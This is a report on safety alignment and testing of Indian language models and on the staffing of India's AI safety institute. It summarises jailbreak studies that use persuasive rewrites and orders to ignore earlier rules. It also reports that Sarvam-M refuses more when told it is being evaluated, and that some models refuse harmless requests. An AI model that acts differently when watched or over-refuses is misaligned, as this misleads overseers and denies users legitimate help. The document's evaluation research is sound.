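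Code-mixing and Latin spelling also make refusal training harder. A man who wants to get into his wife's phone could ask in formal Hindi in Devanagari script or type "Wife ka phone bina bataye kaise unlock karun?" The model receives almost entirely different sequences of tokens in the two cases. Training it to refuse one makes it refuse the other only if it has learned that they mean the same thing.

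Sarvam AI found that Mistral Small correctly answered 82% of a set of school maths problems in Indian languages when they were written in native scripts, but only 44% when the same languages were written in Latin letters. After Sarvam's training, which included both forms, the scores rose to 92% and 82%. Refusals may not behave like mathematics, but it would be risky to assume that they carry over between scripts any better.

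A builder needs safety examples in every form of writing that people use. Sarvam translated about a third of Sarvam-M's general training examples into ten Indian languages. Half of these translations were in native script, a quarter were code-mixed and a quarter were in Latin letters. None of the models Sarvam tried wrote good answers to code-mixed or romanised prompts, so it generated answers in the formal language and converted them with its own translation models.

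Using this method for safety data would carry extra risks. If the converter drops a "nahin" ("not"), a warning becomes an instruction. Translation also keeps the content of the original, so a jailbreak about an American sheriff is still about an American sheriff in Hindi. A native speaker would more likely write about a local police inspector and use slang that no translator would produce.

A computer can check a mathematical answer against the solution, but a person or a classifier has to read an answer to decide whether it is safe, and must be able to do so in Hindi too. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a classifier built to do this in Indian languages. One version classified models' answers correctly 87% of the time in English, 81% in Hindi and 79% in Kannada. If a builder used it to assign rewards, nearly one in five Hindi answers would get the wrong reward.

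Sarvam AI had a similar problem scoring the general quality of answers. It asked judge models to choose the better of two answers across 11 languages. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Sarvam fine-tuned this judge and replaced the single digit from 0 to 9 that it wrote as a score with the average of all ten digits weighted by their probabilities, s = Σ i·pᵢ. Together these changes raised accuracy to about 86%. Sarvam could train a safety judge in the same way, though it would need people who can label harmful answers in each language.

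Sarvam doesn't say which languages its 2026 safety data covers. This is the most important detail missing from its account, because a model meant for Indian users could reliably refuse harmful requests in English but not in the languages most of them speak. The data may well include several languages, since Sarvam had already built the tools for translating prompts.

### BharatGen's early checkpoint and what followed

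Param-1-2.9B-Instruct is a chat version of the BharatGen consortium's first text model. BharatGen's document *Param 1-2.9B-Instruct* describes the model as an early checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in training) that is "yet to undergo full-supervised fine-tuning, safety alignment, or rigorous evaluation". Under the heading "Lack of Alignment and Guardrails", the document adds: "A preliminary-level alignment or safety mechanisms have been implemented at this stage."

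The second sentence seems to contradict the first, and its odd grammar suggests a word such as "only" may be missing. Both sentences can be true if the preliminary measure was data filtering, since BharatGen also says it used filtered data to encourage "safety-aware" behaviour. It warns that the model may produce offensive or unsafe content, be jailbroken and answer harmful requests. It restricts the release to research and experimentation and promises better alignment in future versions.

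BharatGen has the only "stated as not done" entry in the table, partly because no other builder listed is as frank about work it has not done.

The Param-1 paper describes safety work more favourably. Pundalik and colleagues write of "safety-aligned instruction-tuning", which doesn't fit easily with the model card's description of safety alignment as future work. They may be describing a different checkpoint, since the card mentions 800,000 training examples, while the paper describes one set of about 473,000 and another of about a million.

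The paper describes in detail how the team filtered its fine-tuning examples. The team used rules and classifiers to remove examples that were offensive, casteist, or politically or religiously sensitive in India. They took extra care with Hindi because ambiguous words make unsafe text harder to detect. Another model then rated the remaining examples, and the team kept only those with full marks for relevance, fluency, helpfulness and how well the answer matched the request.

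Filtering is useful for content safety, but it teaches a model something different from refusal training. If a developer deletes every example about poisoning a neighbour, the model has fewer chances to learn to write casually about poison, but the data also contains no examples of declining to help with it. When a user does ask, the model can only rely on its general training to be helpful. Some refusals may have survived BharatGen's filter, because its published prompt for rating toxicity covers only the answer, and a refusal is usually polite. But the paper describes no set of refusals and no reinforcement-learning stage.

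The team did run one safety test, using ToxiGen, a dataset of more than 270,000 statements about 13 minority groups that is used to check whether a model produces hate speech. Pundalik and colleagues report that Param-1's toxicity was lower than or comparable to that of Sarvam's earlier model and other multilingual models. They give the scores only in a chart, and only for English, so the test doesn't measure abuse in Hindi. The 13 groups don't include caste groups, although the team had filtered its data for casteist content.

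Later releases show little sign of having completed the missing step. In May 2026 BharatGen updated *Param-1-Instruct*, the model's page on the government's AIKosh model repository. The page still describes the model as an early checkpoint and a foundation for "safety testing". It leaves out the warnings on the original card, so people who download the model there aren't warned that it may answer harmful requests.

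The AIKosh page lists AgriParam and FinanceParam, which BharatGen made by fine-tuning Param-1-2.9B-Instruct on agricultural and financial data. Their one-line descriptions don't mention safety training, though BharatGen may have added some. Without it, they probably have the same weaknesses as Param-1-2.9B-Instruct.

BharatGen used some safety data to train a later base model. The model's second stage of pretraining included about 4.9 billion tokens in a category called "RL / Preference / Safety", or about 0.25% of the stage's two trillion tokens. The safety share could be much smaller, because the category also includes reinforcement learning and preference data.

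Param2 is now the most important release. In June 2026, BharatGen's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed about 37,600 downloads for it, compared with 802 for Param-1-2.9B-Instruct. BharatGen calls Param2 an "early post-training checkpoint" and recommends it for uses including chatbots and educational tools. The card gives an estimate of the carbon emissions from training, 194 tonnes, but its benchmark tables have no toxicity score. BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking*, the model's page on AIKosh, doesn't discuss safety training, safety tests or limits. BharatGen doesn't say in the training details that it has completed the safety alignment it promised, though it would have had good reason to say so if it had.

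### The case for diversity in pretraining

Pundalik and colleagues also argue in the Param-1 paper that developers should build India's diversity into pretraining instead of "deferring it to post-hoc alignment". If they are right, this would reduce the need for later alignment. They point out that Indian languages make up about 0.01% of the training data for Meta's Llama models. Such a model learns about the world almost entirely from English text, and fine-tuning then has to correct what it learned with very little data. Param-1's pretraining used 7.5 trillion tokens, while its fine-tuning used at most about a million question-and-answer pairs.

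To remedy this, the team gave Indian text a large share of the training data from the start. They report a share of 25%, but their figures for the first stage of pretraining (1.52 trillion Hindi tokens out of five trillion) come to 30%. All of the Indian-language text was Hindi. They trained Param-1 with an NVIDIA tokenizer instead of their own.

Sarvam's experience supports part of the argument. When Sarvam AI tried to add Indian-language tokens to Mistral Small after pretraining, the model lost much of its knowledge, and extensive fine-tuning didn't restore it. Sarvam concluded that it needed to pretrain its own models.

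The paper offers weaker evidence. The team compared Param-1 with other companies' models, which differ from it in many ways besides when they received the Indian data. They didn't run a direct test, which would compare two models that differ only in that timing. Some of the numbers are also unreliable. In the paper, Param-1 scores 71.4 on both the English and Hindi versions of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but the model card lists its Hindi score as 44.1. A similar-sized Llama model scores lower on Hindi HellaSwag, at 40.0, but higher on a Hindi test of general knowledge, at 35.0 to Param-1's 30.7.

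Training on a lot of Hindi text could improve safety, because a model has to interpret a request correctly before it can recognise it as harmful. Such a model is more likely to detect a veiled threat or a caste insult. It may also be less likely to repeat foreign stereotypes about Indians, because its training data includes Indians' descriptions of themselves.

A model can understand a harmful request without refusing it, and a better grasp of Hindi also makes it better at following dangerous instructions in Hindi. Adding Hindi text to the training data also adds Hindi abuse. The paper describes pretraining filters for low-quality documents, duplicates and personal information, but it describes toxicity filtering only for the fine-tuning data.

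Many Indians mix Hindi and English when they write, but BharatGen added this important kind of diversity only at the fine-tuning stage. During pretraining, it sorted documents by language, partly to avoid code-mixing. Diverse pretraining data gives safety training a better base, but BharatGen would still need somebody to do that training.

### The February 2026 commitments

Four of the builders, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, have also made public promises. They took part in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which a group of AI developers announced at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names the four as Indian participants, and The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists them with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other foreign companies. Neither mentions Krutrim, Chariot or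 Gan AI, but both lists are partial.

The two commitments are voluntary. Under the first, companies share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* says this is meant to help governments make policy on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation". The second is to improve how companies evaluate AI systems across languages and cultures.

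As these accounts describe them, neither commitment requires a builder to test for harmful output, publish safety scores, report incidents or employ anyone to work on safety. This fits the direction of the global summit series, which began at Bletchley Park in 2023 with the existential risks of frontier AI. Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, describes how the series gradually broadened until the New Delhi summit put AI's real-world impact at the centre. That summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South, according to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

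A builder could still meet the second commitment through safety work, such as testing whether its model refuses harmful requests in Tamil as often as in English. But testing the model's Tamil grammar would also meet it. The Indian-language benchmark that Sarvam published the following month was closer to a grammar test, since it scored answers on fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length.

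## What safety tests of Indian models have found

Outside researchers have tested Sarvam's models far more than those of any other Indian builder. Sarvam-M, its 2025 model, refuses about four in five openly harmful requests in Indian languages, which compares well with foreign models on the same prompts. But when a harmful request comes with a persuasive excuse, the model gives a harmful answer most of the time. There is much less evidence on Sarvam's 2026 models. An early December 2026 search of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no outside safety test of a model from BharatGen, Krutrim, Gnani.ai or Chariot.

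### Scores for three Sarvam models

Only one test covers all three of Sarvam-M, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B. It is a public set of 212 prompts on subjects such as caste, corruption, health rumours and regional stereotypes. Most are in English and some are in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The publisher graded the answers with its own software, which scores each one from 0 to 10 on eight qualities. Overall, the 30B and 105B models each scored 7.43 and Sarvam-M scored 7.24. On safety alone, the 30B model scored 8.70, the 105B model 8.72 and Sarvam-M 8.20.

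The newer models' higher safety scores fit Sarvam's account of the safety training it gave them, but the grading is too weak to confirm it. The publisher used a single grader and had no human baseline. The software left 22 of the 636 answers without a score. In at least two of those, the model refused as the publisher wanted, once when asked to translate a sexist message and once when asked to list caste slurs.

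The software also seems to give high marks to bad answers at times. One Hinglish prompt asks whether dengue can be treated without seeing a doctor. Sarvam-M answered yes, in mild cases, while the two newer models answered no. The publisher lists dangerous medical advice in Hinglish among Sarvam-M's faults, yet its software gave Sarvam-M's answer the highest overall mark of the three. A gap of 0.2 points between models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

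### Openly harmful requests in six languages

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison with foreign models. The team, at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in Pilani, took 199 harmful requests from an AI4Bharat dataset and used Claude Opus to translate them into five Indian languages. They added 200 harmless requests in each language, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They gave the same prompts to Sarvam-M, Google's Gemma 3 and two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemma 4 31B then labelled each answer as a refusal or not, with the name of the model that wrote it hidden.

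The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model refused when the prompt did not mention a test. The last column gives the percentage of harmless requests each model refused across all six languages.

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 82.4 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 76.9 | 77.9 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9 | 79.9 | 76.4 | 74.9 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 6.3 |
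| Qwen3 32B | 80.9 | 76.4 | 70.4 | 64.8 | 66.8 | 63.8 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.9 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 59.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 8.6 |

Of the four models, Sarvam-M has the most consistent refusal rate across languages. Its rate in Telugu, its worst language, is 5.5 points lower than in English, while Qwen3's is 17 points lower in Kannada than in English. Gemma has a higher average over the five Indian languages, 83% to Sarvam-M's 79%, but only because of its higher rates in Telugu and Kannada. In those two languages it also refuses 12.5% and 14.5% of harmless requests, compared with 3.5% and 6.5% for Sarvam-M, so some of its apparent safety comes from a general reluctance to answer.

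Sarvam-M complied with about one harmful request in five. That is a surprisingly good result for a model whose makers described no refusal training, and it suggests that Sarvam-M learned to refuse from the models that generated its training data.

Garg and colleagues also told the models that they were in a formal safety evaluation. Sarvam-M's refusals of harmful requests rose from about 80% to 90% across the six languages. Its refusals of harmless requests nearly doubled, from 4.8% to 9.1%, so it became more cautious with both kinds of request. A test that a model can recognise may therefore overstate how safely it responds to ordinary users.

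The study has two main weaknesses. Its prompts are translated from English, so they miss much of what an Indian user would ask for. Its Telugu refusal rates are also probably too high. A Telugu speaker who checked 320 of the grader's labels disagreed with 68, and in each case the grader had recorded a refusal where the speaker saw compliance.

In a small trial by the IT ministry, Sarvam-M did no worse than four foreign models. *Inspect India Evals* gave each model five prompts per task, and all five models refused all five harmful requests. A model that refuses only 80% of such requests would pass that test about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In a separate task on Aadhaar, digital payments and other public systems, Sarvam-M and Gemma 2 27B handled all five prompts correctly, while DeepSeek-R1 14B handled one. The gap between DeepSeek-R1 14B and each of those two models was the only statistically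 significant difference in the trial, and only barely so (p = 0.048).

There are other reasons not to rely on these numbers. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the models tested, and it also graded the answers that simple rules couldn't settle. Sarvam-M's score on a composite fairness index is 80% in the paper's abstract but 76.6% in its results table. The ministry recommends at least 50 prompts per task for a proper comparison.

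### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's safety training. For *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to rewrite each of 300 harmful questions in six persuasive styles. They translated these into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi with Google Translate, which gave 7,200 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how harmful each answer was, and the team counted the top two ratings as successful jailbreaks.

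About 70% of the prompts succeeded against Sarvam-M. The rate was 77% for Qwen3 8B, 74% for Gemma 3 4B, about 70% for Llama 3.1 8B and about 40% for Nanda, a 10-billion-parameter Hindi model based on Llama. Sarvam-M, with 24 billion parameters, did no better than Llama 3.1 8B, a foreign model a third of its size.

The two studies used different questions and different graders, so their results don't show that persuasion cuts Sarvam-M's refusals from 80% to 30%. The 300 questions also cover political lobbying and financial advice. A model can break a company's usage policy on these subjects without endangering anyone, so the 70% probably includes some answers that most people would find harmless.

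A low jailbreak rate can be misleading too. Nanda's rate was 68% in Hindi but only 26% in Bengali and 23% in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues think this is because the model is worse at those two languages, and a garbled answer is less likely to be counted as harmful. As such a model gets better at Punjabi, it may become more dangerous in that language unless its safety training also improves.

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports much worse figures for an older Sarvam model. The study tested twelve models on 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages and scored the answers with fixed rules instead of an AI grader. People checked 600 of the scores and mostly agreed with them. When models had to reply in a set format that included an option to refuse, attacks succeeded 96% of the time against Sarvam 1 Base and 51% of the time against GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded almost every time against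 all twelve models when they could reply freely.

But nearly nine in ten of these prompts wrap a harmless task, based on a Wikipedia passage, in instructions such as an order to ignore earlier rules. The scoring counts any failure to refuse as a jailbreak, even when the model has followed a suspicious order without telling anyone how to hurt people. Sarvam 1 Base also put fewer than a fifth of its answers in the required format, so the 96% may reflect its formatting as much as its safety.

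In the same study, 39% of Sarvam 1 Base's answers to openly harmful requests contained words from a list of unsafe terms or a marker planted in the prompt. No other model exceeded 2%. Base models tend to continue the text they receive, so Sarvam 1 Base may just have repeated the request. The result is weak evidence about Sarvam's current chat models.

### Caste, religion and gender

Many bias tests are easier to grade because they have fixed answers. *BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025) contains 392,864 multiple-choice items in English and seven Indian languages. They cover 13 social categories, including caste, religion, region and gender. A typical item describes two people with surnames from different castes and asks which is good at business. If the passage doesn't give the answer, the right choice is "unknown".

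The usual bias score for such passages is

(S − N) / n,

where S is the number of times the model picks the stereotyped group, N the number of times it picks the other group, and n the number of questions. This can miss obvious prejudice. Suppose the stereotype is that Dalits do low-status jobs. A model gets 50 questions asking who has the low-status job and always picks the Dalit, then 50 asking who has the high-status job and always picks the other person. S and N are both 50, so its bias score is zero. Tomar and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the share of all answers that fit the stereotype, and on this the same model scores 100%.

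The main comparison in the BharatBBQ paper covers Sarvam-1 (an early model with two billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Phi-3.5-mini and Bloomz 7B. Gemma was the least biased on average and Bloomz the most. Sarvam-1 had low accuracy and often gave stereotyped answers. On the American test that BharatBBQ adapts, Sarvam-1's bias score was close to zero when the passage left the answer open, and the bias appeared only with the Indian questions. Sarvam-M was modestly less biased than Sarvam-1.

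Sarvam-1's result may partly reflect weak comprehension, since a model choosing at random among the three options would give a stereotyped answer a third of the time. Multiple-choice questions also can't show what a model would write if a manager asked it for a reference for a Dalit job applicant.

Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, come closer to that kind of use. They asked nine models, including Sarvam 105B, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for advice on salaries, pay rises, job offers and freelance prices. The 39,150 prompts are in English and Hinglish. Each user mentions one of 87 identities, such as a caste, a religion or a disability, and everything else stays the same. Because the answers are numbers, no grader has to interpret them. For two users who get the figures a and b, the gap is

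|a − b| / ((a + b) / 2) × 100.

If a model suggests ₹9 lakh (₹900,000) a year to one graduate and ₹11 lakh to another with identical marks, the gap is 20%. The average gap across all models and prompts was 20.2%.

That is a lot of money, but the figure is an average for nine models, so it doesn't show whether Sarvam 105B does better or worse than the foreign ones. It also ignores direction, so a model whose numbers varied at random would have a large gap without consistently disadvantaging any group. Nair and colleagues therefore also measured how consistently each model ranked the same groups high or low. The prompts cover only technology workers, who are hardly typical of India's workforce.

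Comparing bias across languages is harder still. *Lost in Translation* (2026) warns that a lower score on a translated bias test doesn't mean a model is fairer, and advises against using its own per-model scores to choose a model. Refusals cause another problem. *IndiCASA* (2025) notes that Gemma models often declined to respond to prompts that mentioned caste or religion. A model that does this repeats few stereotypes, but it may also refuse to help a Dalit student who asks how to report discrimination.

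### Vatsa's claim that India has no safety benchmark

In October 2026, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur who works on AI, said India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". According to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), he also said that no scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India.

Taken literally, the first statement is false. Researchers at Indian institutions had published at least four by then:

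| Benchmark | Indian institution | What it tests | What it borrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomar and colleagues | IIT Bombay | Social bias | Adapts an American bias test |
| *Inspect India Evals* | IT ministry | Refusals, jailbreaks, bias | Runs on a British government platform |
| Mondal and colleagues | IIT Jodhpur and IIT Patna | Jailbreaks | Reuses English questions; GPT-5.1 rewrote them |
| Nair and colleagues | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham | Bias in pay advice | No foreign template |

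Two of the researchers behind the jailbreak benchmark work at Vatsa's own institute, and their paper came out the month before he spoke.

He may have used "independently" strictly, to rule out any benchmark that depends on foreign questions or software. That would exclude three of the four, but not the pay-advice benchmark, whose designers wrote their own prompts and had native speakers check the Hinglish. He could exclude that one only by saying that bias isn't a safety problem, which few people who work on Indian models would accept.

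A better definition would count a safety benchmark only if Indian researchers made it and model builders routinely report scores on it. Vatsa's remark about which benchmarks models use suggests that he had something like this in mind. On the evidence found, none of the four benchmarks meets this definition. For example, BharatBBQ comes from IIT Bombay, which leads BharatGen, but BharatGen reports no score on it in the model card for Param2.

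The only benchmark found in a builder's own results is *IndicSafe*, by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), two researchers at Oracle America. They wrote 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religious hatred and health rumours, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages. The researchers tested ten foreign models and no Indian ones. GPT-4o graded the answers and rated 18.7% of them unsafe, ranging from 1% for Grok-3 to almost 50% for Qwen 1.5. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports the builder's own score for a model called Evon, which was 85.62 on the benchmark's harmful instructions.

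Builders can use existing safety tests, several of which are free to download, but someone has to run them and judge the models' answers.

### How much work a full test takes

Suppose a builder wants to test a model in all 22 listed languages, on 10 kinds of harm, with 50 prompts for each combination. That makes

22 × 10 × 50 = 11,000 answers.

At two minutes per answer, one person would need about 367 hours, or nine working weeks, to read and judge the answers from one version of one model. Sarvam launched two large models in February 2026, so judging one version of each would have taken one person 18 weeks.

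No one person could do all the reading, because nobody reads all 22 languages well enough. The builder would need at least one speaker each for most of them, and could hire these people for a few days, since each would have about 17 hours of reading. The lasting job is writing the prompts, training the readers, settling their disagreements and repeating the process for the next version.

Automatic grading greatly reduces the amount people have to read. A language model can label 11,000 answers in a few hours, and people then check a sample to test its accuracy. Checking 50 answers in each of 22 languages takes about 37 hours, less than one working week, but gives only a rough estimate for each language. If the grader is right on 85% of the sample, its true accuracy could easily be 75% or 95%. Checking 320 per language, as Garg's team did, would take about 235 hours, or nearly six weeks. The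 builder could reuse the result for later versions of its model as long as it kept the same grader and the answers didn't change too much.

Graders may be less accurate in languages with little digital text, because their training data contained less of them. The classifiers in *IndicGuard* were less accurate in each of ten Indian languages than in English, even when trained for a single language. At 81% accuracy, about 2,090 of the 11,000 labels would be wrong. All ten are large languages, so the gap with English would probably be wider for Santali or Bodo.

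These errors don't just add noise. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of prompts in both Hindi and Santali. The grader wrongly flags 5% of safe answers in each language, but it catches 90% of the harmful answers in Hindi and only 60% in Santali. The builder would then see

- Hindi: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22% harmful
- Santali: 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 16% harmful

The model looks safer in Santali only because the grader understands Santali less well.

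The Telugu labels in Garg's study look like a real case of this. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The grader and the native speaker agreed on 78.8% of the Telugu labels, when chance would give about 52%, so κ was 0.56. In Hindi it was 0.91. The team also ran a second AI grader, GPT-6 Luna, and in Telugu it agreed with the first one almost as well as in English, at 0.88. Adding another AI grader therefore wouldn't have revealed the problem, which took a Telugu speaker to find. Four prompts account for 46 of the 68 disagreements, however, so the cause may be those prompts rather than the grader's Telugu in general.

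Grading errors can also make models look less consistent than they are. In IndicSafe, a model's answers to all 12 translations of a prompt got the same label only 12.8% of the time. In a check of 400 answers, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found 8.25% false negatives and 3.8% false positives. If the grader mislabels answers at random at that combined rate of about 12%, even a consistent model would get 12 matching labels only about a fifth of the time (0.88¹² ≈ 0.22). The models probably do behave differently in different languages, but the 12.8% figure overstates how much.

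The tests found for this report include no safety or bias results for nine of the 22 listed languages: Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri, Sanskrit, Santali and Sindhi.

### What test scores reveal about staffing

A poor score may mean that the builder has nobody working on safety, but it can have other causes, such as a lack of data. Even a full-time safety specialist will struggle to train a model to recognise caste abuse in Odia if she can't find examples of it.

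A lower refusal rate may also be the builder's choice, because a model that refuses more harmful requests usually refuses more harmless ones too. In Kannada, Gemma 3 refused 93% of harmful requests and one in seven harmless ones, while Sarvam-M refused 78% of harmful requests and one in fifteen harmless ones. A company that makes an advice service for farmers could reasonably prefer Sarvam-M, because a farmer who can't get an answer about pesticide may guess the dose.

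A good score is also weak evidence of a developer's safety staffing. Sarvam-M refused more harmful requests in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada than either Qwen model, although Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is a far larger company than Sarvam. If Sarvam-M learned its refusals from other companies' models, safety staff at those companies deserve part of the credit.

Seeing what a builder does about a known weakness would be more informative. Garg's prompts are public, and running each of them once on Sarvam 105B would take about 2,400 answers. Suppose it refused many more of the harmful prompts than Sarvam-M did, in Telugu and Kannada as well as in English, without refusing more of the harmless ones. Then somebody at Sarvam has probably put serious work into refusals in Indian languages, unless Sarvam trained the model on those prompts. Even a real improvement wouldn't show that anyone there works mainly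 on safety.

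## The IndiaAI Safety Institute and the government's safety posts

India announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. A government institute could do safety work that the model builders don't do, but twenty-two months later this one appears to have no director, and there is no public sign that it has any researchers. IndiaAI, the government division that runs the IndiaAI Mission, advertised four posts in 2026 to manage the institute or the safety projects around it. Another government agency advertised for someone to test AI systems directly, but those systems are government applications, not sovereign models.

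### From consultation to job adverts

In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house of Parliament, asked whether the institute would be an adviser rather than a regulator, and whether the government had settled how to select its members. The first question matters to the builders because a regulator could make them submit their models for testing. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, answered neither question in MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). He described progress across the whole Mission and listed 27 places that would get data labs. His only statement about the institute was that the government had held a consultation on its "framework, scope, and operational model".

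The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute the following month, alongside a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The model project has since moved much faster than the institute. The ministry chose Sarvam as its first builder within three months, and Sarvam launched its two large models in February 2026. IndiaAI didn't advertise for a director of the institute until that May.

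Official texts don't agree on whether the institute exists:

| Date | Official text | Status of the institute |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Answer in Parliament | Under consultation |
| January 2025 | Announcement | Still to set up |
| May 2025 | Call for partners | "Has been established" |
| February 2026 | Summary of the governance guidelines | One of several new bodies to establish |
| May 2026 | Director's advert | Scope of work still to finalise |
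| July 2026 | Answer in Parliament | "Is being established" |
| September 2026 | General manager's advert | "Establishment and build-out" still need support |
| October 2026 | Remarks by the Mission's chief operating officer | Formal constitution still to come |

Only the call for partners presents the institute as already operating. IndiaAI was inviting universities and companies to join, so it had a reason to present the institute that way. It may also have meant only that the ministry had approved the institute and given it a mandate. More than a year later, Prasada told Parliament that work to establish it was still under way, as ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) reports. In October, according to Business Standard, the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said the Mission would fund more safety projects after the institute was formally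 constituted. The institute most likely exists as a programme inside the Mission but is not yet an organisation with its own head and staff. Commentators have treated it as missing altogether, as in Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion piece from the same month.

According to IndiaAI's *Director*, the institute's new director would finalise its scope of work and recruit a team of "researchers, engineers, and policy specialists". This suggests that in May 2026 the institute had neither a settled scope nor a full research team.

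Applications closed on 2 June. A web search and a news search on 6 December 2026 found no report that anyone had got the job. The Mission does announce senior appointments, so one would probably have left some trace. Asianet Newsable reports that the Mission posted on X on 5 June to welcome a new chief executive and Shrivastava as chief operating officer. This change of leadership, three days after applications closed, may have slowed the hiring. The September advert for the general manager does not mention a director and lists the post as reporting to "Mission leadership". The director's post was most likely still vacant in early December, though a quiet appointment in the autumn is possible.

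The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does have a director's post, but its director resigned in July 2026 after three months. Arvind Raman was to take over, according to Mullick (2026), in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*. Britain is also further ahead in tools, since India's IT ministry used a British government platform for its own trial of Sarvam-M.

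### The hub and its cells

The institute has a hub-and-spoke design. The hub is a central office that the Mission "incubates", and the spokes are outside partners that do much of the technical work. In the May 2025 call, IndiaAI told each partner to set up a dedicated "cell" within its own organisation. The institute would then assign each cell work based on the partner's expertise and what it had offered to do. For example, a university might test whether models refuse harmful requests in Tamil, while a security company might try to trick AI agents into leaking data.

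The hub's staff work on contract for IndiaAI, a division of the Digital India Corporation, which the IT ministry set up. The partners presumably employ their own cells' staff and pay them from the Mission's money, since the call refers applicants to the terms for grants-in-aid, which the government gives organisations for stated purposes.

The number of safety jobs at the institute therefore depends mostly on how the cells are staffed. Ten cells with three full-time testers each would give India 30 dedicated safety roles, but there would be none if the cells relied on professors helping out for an afternoon a week. The call doesn't specify how many people a cell should have or whether they must work on safety full-time.

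The number of partners is also unclear. IndiaAI extended the deadline by a month, to 9 July 2025, and searches on 6 December 2026 found no number or list of chosen partners. The government publicised the winners of its safety grants in October 2025, so it would probably have publicised any partners too. In May 2026 the director's duties still included "establishing" partnerships with universities, startups and industry. IndiaAI may have chosen some partners by then without giving them any work, but there is no evidence of a functioning cell.

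One advantage of the design for India is that universities in different states could find readers of most of the 22 listed languages on campus, whereas no central office could keep readers of all 22 on its staff. The weakness is that the cells depend on the hub to assign work, so a university with testers ready to start would still have to wait.

Universities, startups and other companies could all apply to host a cell, and nothing in the listed eligibility rules excludes a model builder. IIT Bombay, which leads BharatGen, could have applied, and so could Sarvam. A cell inside a builder would have easy access to the builder's models and to the engineers who could fix them. But it would also be testing its employer's product, so the institute would need somebody independent to check the results.

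The budget also limits the institute's size. Unless the ministry has added money since February 2025, the Safe and Trusted AI pillar has ₹20.46 crore over five years for both the institute and the funded projects. If the institute gets half, it has about ₹2 crore a year. At ₹30 lakh (₹3 million) a year per researcher, including equipment and overheads, that is enough for about seven people across the hub and all its cells. Both assumptions are illustrative, but no plausible split of this budget would pay for a large institute.

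### What the advertised posts involve

In 2026 the government advertised at least five contract posts connected with AI safety, each for one person. Four were at IndiaAI and one was at the National e-Governance Division (NeGD), which helps ministries run digital services and, like IndiaAI, is part of the Digital India Corporation. The table compares the posts' listed duties, and a dash means the advert doesn't list that duty.

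| Duty | Director | General manager | Assistant manager, projects | Assistant manager, pillar | AI Safety Researcher (NeGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications closed | 2 June | 21 September | 14 January | 21 September | 23 August |
| Strategy | Leads the institute | Leads the pillar | – | – | – |
| Building the institute | Settles scope, recruits team | Supports design and build-out | – | – | – |
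| Testing AI systems | Oversees | Leads, with technical teams and outside evaluators | – | Arranges logistics | Carries out |
| Research and grants | Commissions research | Designs grants and challenges | Summarises proposals, tracks milestones | Tracks deliverables | Follows research and turns it into tests |
| Standards and rules | Directs drafting of guidelines | Works with regulators | – | Handles correspondence | Adds safety requirements to procurement |

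The director has the broadest job. One of its twelve duties is overseeing red-teaming and risk assessment of AI systems "developed and deployed in India", which would include the sovereign models. Most of the others concern partnerships, reports, recruitment and representing the institute abroad. Until there is a team, the director would have few tests to oversee. The director would therefore be more a safety administrator than a researcher, but could do more than anyone else to create research jobs.

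IndiaAI's *General Manager* describes a job that overlaps heavily with the director's. Both post-holders would develop safety tools and standards, build partnerships, follow developments abroad and take charge of model evaluation. The main difference is that the general manager would run the whole pillar, including its budget and grants. Evaluation is again a small part of the job, one duty in ten, and other people would carry out the tests. This is also an administrative post under the definition used here.

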